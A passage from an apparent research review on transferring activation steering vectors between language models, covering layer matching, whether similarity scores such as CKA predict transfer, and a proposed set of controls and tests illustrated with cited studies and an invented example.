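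*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* describes a method that fits a map between two models' output vectors for 100,000 tokens and applies it to the steering vector, without using activations from the middle layers. The method relies on the residual stream to preserve much of an earlier change through to the output. Vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, were transferred from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter version. In most cases, their response curves were similar to those of vectors made in the larger model itself. Vectors also reduced toxic text when transferred between sizes of GPT-2, but the largest version used a multiplier of 4 where the others used 20.

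Chen and colleagues had more uneven results with the same sizes of Gemma 2. They fitted maps in both directions at once, with a penalty that encouraged each map to reverse the other. When they mapped the small model's activations into the large model and let it continue from there, the large model's prediction error was 39% higher than usual. They then transferred steering vectors that make a model reply in another language. They set the steering strength by measuring how far the target model's activations lie along the transferred vector when it reads text in that language.

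On average, the transferred vectors increased replies in the intended language. But the vectors for individual languages tended either to work about as well as native ones or to have almost no effect. Vectors for more common languages transferred better, possibly because the team fitted the maps on general internet text, in which rare languages seldom appear. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

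Results between families are mixed. Pinto describes a study by Agarwal (2026) that moved vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models and counted how often steering had an effect at the best strength for each pair. Transferred vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of transferred vectors was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Native vectors beat the baseline by only about two percentage points, so a loss in transfer would be hard to detect with this measure.

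Armstrong and colleagues cite a more discouraging result by Syed (2026), who used ridge regression to move a direction linked to misaligned behaviour across four model families. The moved direction changed behaviour, which would have looked like a successful transfer without a control, but random directions changed it about as much.

### Which layer to move a vector to

A transfer map connects one layer of the source model to one layer of the target model, and researchers have no settled rule for pairing them. Bello and colleagues recommend layers at similar relative depths, but the maps listed in their appendix join layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, about 77% of the way through, to layer 20 of the larger one, about 48% of the way through. Chen and colleagues picked the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated most with the source layer's. For the Gemma models, this paired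 layer 20 with layer 33, at almost the same relative depth. Both choices produced some successful steering, so matching layers precisely doesn't seem to be essential.

Matching layers by similarity also doesn't guarantee that the chosen layer can be steered. Armstrong and colleagues moved most refusal vectors at the middle layer, where nearly all their models responded. In Qwen2.5-72B, even the model's own vector caused no refusals at the middle layer at any strength, but it was fully effective at a layer three-quarters of the way through. Transfer between middle layers would have failed there, although the same vector might work at a later layer. Steering the target with its own vector first would have revealed the problem.

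### Whether similarity predicts transfer

Armstrong and colleagues measured neighbourhood agreement (0.37 on average at the middle layer, with k = 10) and CKA (0.84), but did not correlate either with how well steering transferred. If neighbourhood agreement predicted transfer, a vector should keep more of its effect when moved between models with higher agreement.

The comparison of model families gives a rough, indirect test of whether steering vectors transfer better between more similar models. Models from the same family were more alike, with a correlation of 0.71 between their tables of distances, compared with 0.53 for models from different families. Yet when the map was fitted on ordinary questions, refusal vectors kept 58% of their effect within families and 53% between them, a difference well within the uncertainty. When relevant requests were added to the fitting data, the vectors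 kept 102% in both cases.

Similarity did predict how well a linear map fitted. Across pairs, the correlation between the two was 0.58 to 0.67, depending on the layer. But a well-fitting map doesn't necessarily carry a steering vector well, as Sadeghi and Becker's results show. "Fit" here is the share of variation in the target's activations that the map explains on neutral text, and the last two columns give the share of the native steering effect:

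| Source and target | Fit | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.56 | 64% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.70 | 44% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.50 | 54% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.69 | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.48 | 62% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.53 | 69% | 81% |

The maps into Gemma fitted best, but truthfulness vectors transferred worst there. The rank correlation between fit and steering is about −0.5 for truthfulness and 0.4 for sentiment. Six pairs are too few to establish either relationship, but there is no sign of a strong positive one. Fit on the concept's own texts may matter more, since both this fit and transfer were better for sentiment than for truthfulness in every pair.

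The table also shows that a truthfulness vector kept 44% of its effect when moved from Llama to Gemma and 62% when moved from Gemma to Llama. Neighbourhood agreement between the two models is the same in both directions, so no score of this kind can predict that difference. Armstrong and colleagues found that recovery depends heavily on the target model. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, average recovery ranged from 12% when Qwen2.5-7B was the target to 81% when Gemma-2-2B was.

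A measure that uses the target's later layers did somewhat better. Armstrong and colleagues ran the target on ordinary questions, replaced its activations with ones mapped from the source, and measured how much the target's next-token probabilities changed. For a given target, sources that caused less change tended to provide better refusal vectors. Choosing the source by this measure raised average recovery from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

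Similarity may look like a weak predictor in these experiments because it hardly varies, since all the models are language models with broadly similar activations. Murphy and Brostow found much weaker transfer between language models and image classifiers, which are less alike. Similarity may therefore help to identify which kinds of models are promising for transfer, but be of little use for predicting which of two language models a vector will work better in.

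Moving steering vectors between languages within one model is a useful analogy for moving them between models, because the later layers stay the same and only the inputs change. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that a steering vector transfers better between languages whose activations are more similar. This is consistent with the view that similarity predicts transfer.

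*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports a different pattern across 17 languages. Probes transferred less well between languages whose syntax differed more (correlation −0.66 over 272 ordered pairs). Steering raised the model's preference for grammatical sentences more than random vectors did, but its success did not vary with the syntactic distance between languages. The probe result partly reflects measurement problems, since probes were also less reliable within the languages that differ most from the others, and in four languages they were no better than chance. The distances also measure differences in grammar rather than activations, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Still, if probing and steering can follow different patterns within one model, where the later layers are identical, there is even less reason to expect them to match between two models.

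## Tests that would support moving a steering vector

Establishing that a steering vector works in another model requires steering that model and measuring the results, because neither a similarity score nor a successful probe can show that it will. There is no established standard for this test. The procedure described here combines parts of published experiments and has not been tested as a whole.

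### Stating the claim

A transferred vector might match the native one in its average effect, its side effects or its mechanism (the parts of the downstream network it works through). Each kind of match needs different evidence. For example, a transferred refusal vector could cause as many refusals as the native one but, unlike the native one, make the model worse at arithmetic. The two vectors would then match only in average effect. The mechanism matters to a researcher who wants to explain how the target model refuses, but it may not matter to a developer who just wants refusals.

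The claim should also say what the moved vector's effects are being compared with. Murphy and Brostow's mapped vectors had roughly the same side effects as the target model's native vectors, but not the same ones as in the source model. It helps to set the threshold for success beforehand, as Sadeghi and Becker did, because a ratio of 0.7 can easily be interpreted as either success or failure once the results are in.

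### Inputs, directions, layers and strengths

Researchers should use different inputs for fitting the map, choosing the steering strength and running the final test. Otherwise, a strength that happened to suit one set of prompts will look better than it is.

The next step is to steer the target with native vectors for several concepts at several layers, to find out where it can be steered. If a native vector does very little, dividing the moved vector's effect by the native vector's effect mostly produces noise. Pinto dropped a model unless the vector changed the behaviour by at least 25 percentage points in chat. Armstrong and colleagues also required coherent text. In Gemma-2-27B, removing the model's own refusal direction stopped the refusals but made every response repetitive, so they didn't use it as a reference for that test. Success with one concept is not enough, because plateau-breaking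 angles differ between directions.

Steering strengths should be expressed as fractions of the typical activation length in each model. Pinto's rule is to test at least five strengths, with the largest at least four times the smallest and the half-effect point inside the range. Only one of the 25 pairs of response curves in his earlier study met this rule. He also set an upper limit at the strength where the real vector no longer separated chat from agent behaviour by more than random vectors did.

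### Controls

At every strength, the transferred vector needs several others to compare it with:

| Vector added to the target | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Native vector | The behaviour is hard to steer in this model |
| Random direction with an equal side effect | Any disturbance of this size changes the behaviour |
| Source vector carried by a shuffled map | Any vector along directions the target commonly uses would work |
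| Random source direction carried by the real map | The map turns every vector into something effective |

Researchers make a shuffled map by fitting it on mismatched pairs, such as the source's "dog" with the target's "violin". The shuffled map still points in directions along which the target's activations vary, but it no longer reflects any correspondence between the models. When Murphy and Brostow steered one half of an image in Qwen3-VL, the model named the new object there in 92% of tests with the real rotation, 100% with the native vector and 0% with a shuffled rotation.

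Applying the real map to a random source direction would reveal a different mistake. If someone wrongly adds the map's offset to every vector, the random vectors receive it too, so any effect of the offset also appears in the control.

The random direction should have as large a side effect as the steering vector. A random direction that only matches the vector's length may hardly disturb the model, which would make it too easy to beat.

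Murphy and Brostow also ran a control without a source model. They took word vectors from GloVe, a method that uses only how often words occur together in text, and rotated them into Qwen3-VL. These vectors made the model name the new object in 51% of tests, compared with 87% for vectors from language models. GloVe vectors have only 300 dimensions, and the language models' vectors scored 74% when their rotation was limited to 300 dimensions. Much, but not all, of the transfer in this experiment therefore needed only word statistics.

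A test also needs a case that ought to pass, because a test that rejects every vector is useless. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether features from a sparse autoencoder affected predictions of particular words by removing each feature and measuring the damage. It then removed directions that should certainly have affected those predictions. In two of four setups, the test often gave the wrong result even for these directions, so a feature's failure in those setups meant little. In a transfer test, the native vector can serve as the case that ought to pass.

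### An invented example

Suppose a team measures how far each vector raises the log-odds of some behaviour. The numbers are invented:

| Strength | Native effect | Transferred effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.22 |

A test only at strength 0.05 would suggest that the transferred vector keeps 80% of the native effect, enough for "strong sharing" by Sadeghi and Becker's threshold. Someone might then raise the strength to 0.2 to get a larger effect. The native vector's effect would peak there, but the transferred vector would have only a quarter as much effect. At 0.4, the transferred vector would push the behaviour in the wrong direction.

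The ratio at the lowest strength is also the least certain. If each effect has an independent standard error of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.26 for the ratio of 0.80 and about 0.06 for the ratio of 0.25.

A test at 0.4 alone would mislead in the other direction, because the vector would look worthless in the target even though it has 70% of the native effect at 0.1.

If the transferred vector only needed a different strength, its curve would reach the same peak as the native vector's, but at that other strength. Its highest measured effect is 0.7, or 44% of the native peak, so it probably also has a lower maximum. The true peak could still lie between strengths 0.1 and 0.2, and the example tests only four strengths, too few to meet Pinto's rule. A measurement at a strength of about 0.14 would help.

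### Comparing the whole pattern of output changes

Two vectors can raise the same behaviour equally and differ in everything else they do. Some vectors are stronger than others, and some words rise under almost any vector, so Murphy and Brostow removed both tendencies before comparing side effects on other words. If Δ_st is the change in the log-probability of word t when steering towards word s, the adjusted change is

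Δ_st − (average for vector s) − (average for word t) + (overall average)

For example, suppose steering towards "dog" raises "puppy" by 5 and "orchestra" by 3, while steering towards "violin" raises both by 3. The averages are 4 for the "dog" vector, 3 for the "violin" vector, 4 for "puppy", 3 for "orchestra" and 3.5 overall. The adjusted changes are:

| | puppy | orchestra |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "dog" | 0.5 | −0.5 |
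| Towards "violin" | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The link between "violin" and "orchestra" was hard to see in the original numbers because "puppy" rises easily under both vectors. Without this adjustment, two unrelated vectors could seem to have similar side effects because the same words rise under both.

Broad behaviours such as refusal also need tests on longer text. Sadeghi and Becker warn that two vectors with the same KL divergence on neutral sentences may still disrupt particular tasks to different degrees. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes eight evaluators for such side effects, including tests of whether replies address the instruction, fluency, general knowledge, truthfulness and social bias. For a given concept, the suite tests every steering method on the same examples, which is equally important when comparing a native vector with a transferred one.

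It also helps to score a behaviour that the vector should not increase. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports such a test, using paired vectors for rival ethical frameworks and a score for each framework. On two new sets of situations, both vectors either moved both scores in the same direction or left them unchanged in OLMo and Qwen. In Llama they did so on one set and had almost no effect on the other. If a team moved one of these vectors to another model and measured only the score for that vector's framework, the transfer could look successful even though the vector was not specific to that framework.

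### Departures from natural activations and silent units

The team should then measure how far steered activations lie from natural ones at each strength, for both the native and the transferred vector, using the distance between two natural samples as a baseline. If the transferred vector moves activations much further from natural ones than the native vector does for the same effect, it is less likely to keep working in new contexts.

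Distance does not reveal hidden pathways, so the team should also look for units in the downstream network that are active only under steering. For example, they could record each unit's highest value on natural inputs and list the units that exceed it when the model is steered. Some units will exceed it by chance. With 1,000 natural inputs recorded, a new natural input has about a 1 in 1,001 chance of setting a new maximum for any one unit, so a network with 100,000 units would have about 100 new maxima on an ordinary input. The steered count is therefore informative only when compared with the count for held-out natural inputs.

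The team can then cap the listed units at their natural maximum and steer again. If this removes most of the transferred vector's effect but little of the native vector's, the two work through different pathways, even if their average effects match. Capping an equal number of randomly chosen active units would show how much of the loss comes from capping units in general. In a large network many units may each contribute a little, so the result will probably be less clear than in Grant and colleagues' small ReLU circuit.

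### New contexts and new concepts

A vector that works on one kind of prompt may do little on another. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting ignorance on factual questions. Steering increased the share of questions a model declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points when its wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when it kept repeating the same wrong answer. A test set made up mostly of questions where the wrong answers vary would greatly overstate the vector's usefulness.

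Sensitivity estimates also depend on context. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports averaged Jacobians for models that answer questions about images. A Jacobian from one domain, such as object names, worked better than chance in every other domain, but accuracy on activities and object names fell by up to 28 percentage points. A gap remained even when only the prompt differed and the objects were the same. Tests of a vector derived from an averaged Jacobian should therefore include prompts unlike those used for the average.

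Vectors that replace one concept with another, such as Murphy and Brostow's vector from "dog" to "elephant", add a further complication because the old concept may be absent from the input. Such vectors usually made Qwen3-VL output the new object's name when given photographs of the old object. They also did so 38% of the time on unrelated photographs and 26% of the time on plain grey images.

A test on new concepts needs many of them because scores vary between concepts. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes a protocol that sets aside 500 concepts before training and samples 100 of them for the evaluation. Scores across the 500 averaged 1.003 with a standard deviation of 0.221, so the standard error of the average is about 0.02 with 100 concepts and about 0.07 with ten. *Beyond Steering Vector* also warns that picking the best strength for each concept can hide how much a method depends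 on strength. For a concept with no native vector there may be little to tune against, so the rule for setting the strength should stay fixed across all test concepts.

Tests should also report results for each concept, since an average can describe few of them, as with Chen and colleagues' language vectors. Armstrong and colleagues' results varied between repeated runs. When they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the map's data, 97% of 500 runs recovered at least 80% of the native refusal effect, but the worst recovered 44%.

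Results for different pairs of models are not independent, because each of the eleven models appears in 20 of the 110 ordered pairs. Armstrong and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty intervals by resampling models rather than pairs, which made the intervals two to three times as wide.

### Neighbourhood agreement on steered activations

One could try to extend neighbourhood agreement to steering by computing it on steered activations. The obvious version fails. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves all the distances between them unchanged, since

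(h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂

The steered activations therefore have the same neighbours among themselves as before, unless someone rescales their lengths first.

A better version looks for the neighbours of each steered activation among natural ones. Let N_A(i, α) be the k other inputs whose natural activations in model A lie closest to input i's steered activation, and define N_B(i, α) in the same way, with model B's own steering vector. Then

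steered agreement(α) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i, α) ∩ N_B(i, α)| / k

Here α is the steering strength relative to each model's typical activation length. At α = 0, this is the ordinary score. If the score fell as α rose, it would mean steering moves the same input towards different natural inputs in the two models. That would be a useful warning, and the test requires no generated text.

The score becomes less informative at high strengths. The squared distance from a steered activation to a natural activation g is

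‖h − g‖² + 2αv · (h − g) + α²‖v‖²

As α grows, the term −2αv · g increasingly determines which natural activations are closest. Every input eventually has the same neighbours, the natural inputs that lie furthest along v. The score then compares one list from each model instead of averaging over n separate comparisons.

Steered agreement also doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are, since an activation far from the manifold still has k nearest neighbours. More importantly, it still doesn't use the models' outputs. In the invented models A and B, natural activations are (x, 0), and steering with strength α moves them to (x, α). The closest natural activations are always those with the most similar x, so steered agreement is exactly 1 at every strength, yet the outputs differ by 2.5 at α = 1. We could compare outputs instead of neighbours, but that requires running the downstream networks,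 which is most of the work of a direct test.

### Testing similarity scores against behaviour

Researchers can test whether a similarity score predicts transfer by using an existing method. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They chose a reference network, measured how much other networks differed from it in activations and in some behaviour, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of differences.

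CKA did badly on an early check. The team deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those along which activations vary least. CKA didn't show a bigger change than retraining from a different random start would cause until they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, a probe's accuracy at judging sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

The table shows some of their rank correlations for language models. Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two sets of activations after the best rotation:

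| What differs between the networks | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Probe accuracy on sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Random start and deleted directions | Probe accuracy on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Random start of the final training stage | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Random starts of both training stages | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 |
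| Random starts of both training stages | Accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The misleading sentence pairs are the most relevant to steering. Differences between networks' activations on ordinary sentences partly predicted their accuracy on unusual ones, so activations on familiar inputs can contain information about behaviour on unfamiliar ones. But the differences barely predicted accuracy on the last two tasks or for image classifiers on corrupted images. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little between networks for any score to predict it. Studies of transfer could have the same problem, because language models' similarity to one another also varies little.

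Their scores did not include neighbourhood agreement or their behaviours steering, but the same method would apply. Researchers would measure agreement and the share of the native effect for many pairs of models, then correlate the two separately at each steering strength. Agreement might predict transfer under weak steering but not under strong steering, and averaging across strengths would hide this.

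*ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, describes a second way to test a score, by building groups of models whose similarities are known in advance. For steering, one could freeze a model's early layers and retrain its later ones in several ways. Every pair of the resulting models would have a neighbourhood agreement of exactly 1 at the last frozen layer, so the score could not detect any differences in how they respond to steering. The size of those differences would show how much this limitation matters in trained models.

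Some evidence favours similarity scores. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that as representational similarity approached its maximum, the probability that two representations supported nearly the same accuracy approached 1. But representations with low similarity often supported similar accuracy too. This is good evidence about what can be read from activations, but it does not test what a particular downstream network does with an activation that no input produces.

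### Comparing models by perturbing them

Several newer methods change activations or inputs and compare the responses. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* comes closest to a transfer test. It fits a linear map between two models' activations, perturbs the first model's activation at one token position, uses the map to carry the change over to the second model, and compares how the two outputs change.

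The researchers also tried maps that should fail, such as the real map followed by a random rotation. CKA did not change, because it is calculated from the two sets of activations without using the map. Neighbourhood agreement has the same weakness. In Pythia language models, a rule that accepted a map if either CKA or the map's fit was high enough accepted 12 of 20 bad maps. A test that compared output changes rejected all 20 and accepted all four genuine maps. The models had at most 410 million parameters, and the researchers chose the bad maps themselves. Still, this is direct evidence that a perturbation test can detect errors that a similarity score misses.

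A more demanding method can test claims about mechanism. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) learned a rotation for each of two models so that chosen coordinates hold the same information in both. He then swapped those coordinates between the models, in both directions, and checked the behaviour. For instance, small networks learned to give one response for each object they were shown. If one network has been shown three objects and another five, moving the count from the first to the second should make the second respond three times.

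A simpler test connects the first part of one model to the last part of another. Grant explains that this can mislead because the fitted connection runs in only one direction and may use information that has no effect on the first model's own behaviour. Other researchers have even connected networks trained on notably different tasks. Swapping values between models in both directions is stricter, but those values come from natural inputs, so the method tests whether the models share a variable, not whether they respond alike as a steering vector gets longer.

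Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's sensitivity comparison gives a mathematical guarantee, but only for small changes to the input. They choose a family of such changes and summarise each network's average squared sensitivity to them as a matrix, adding a small constant to each matrix so that the guarantee holds. If the distance between two networks' matrices is d, their average squared responses to any mix of the chosen changes differ by at most a factor of e^d, which is about 2 when d = 0.7. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the chosen family, and they note that it does not extend to large, strongly nonlinear ones.

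The choice of family matters. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, researchers tried to match the depth of different recordings by their sensitivity to striped patterns. Using the stripes' orientation and position gave the right match 57% of the time, but adding their spacing lowered this to 47%. A comparison of steering responses should therefore use the directions someone plans to steer along, since adding many irrelevant ones could hide the differences that matter.

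*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) proposes a measure that compares networks by their weights alone, without any inputs, which avoids the problem of untested activations. In principle, it could detect a term like model B's even if no one had found an activation that triggers it. But it works only for networks with special activation functions, and according to the paper, ordinary networks do not seem to allow a practical equivalent.

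### Whether transfer still saves work

One objection to these tests is that if the target has to be steered with native vectors anyway, one might as well use those vectors. This is right for refusal, since the examples that make the map work can also produce a native vector.

Transfer can save work when one map serves many concepts. A team could make native vectors for perhaps 50 concepts, use them to test the map, and then move vectors for concepts that have no native vector. A concept might lack one because labelled examples are expensive, or because someone published a vector without the prompts used to make it. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) follows a similar plan, translating concepts from one labelled model into new ones. Averaged over layers, its rotated vectors scored 5.6 points below native ones on a measure of faithfulness. Linear regression did worse than rotation there but better in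 Murphy and Brostow's experiments, so the test has to use the same kind of map as the final application.

Armstrong and colleagues found that transferring directions for picking out correct answers reduced the need for labels. Directions carried from a labelled source did better than anything they could build from the target's activations without labels. These directions are used to read activations, not to steer, so the result only suggests that transferring steering vectors might also reduce the need for labels.

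The plan's weak point is that concepts without native vectors may be unusual, in which case success on 50 common concepts would overstate success on the rest. For example, Chen and colleagues' vectors transferred better for common languages than for rare ones, and examples are hardest to collect for rare languages. Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score can help because it doesn't require a native vector in the target. Low coverage is a good reason not to use the transferred vector. High coverage doesn't show how the target will respond to strong steering, so it would be sensible to stay within the strengths that worked for the tested concepts.

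### What a finite test can support

The other objection is that no finite test covers every context, and changes that were dormant in the tested contexts can appear in others. This objection has no full answer, but the claim can be limited to the contexts tested. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which compares stages of a network's training by how they respond to further changes, similarly limits its criterion to the interventions and time spans measured.

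In the invented example, the team could claim that the transferred vector has 70% to 80% of the native effect at strengths of 0.05 and 0.1, at one layer and on prompts like those tested. An unqualified claim that the vector works in the target model would go too far, and the team's results at a strength of 0.2 contradict it.

The team can also estimate an upper limit on the failure rate for contexts of the same kind. If 300 randomly chosen contexts produce no failures, the failure rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would give 300 successes in a row only about 5% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to contexts from a different source, or to prompts written to make the vector fail.
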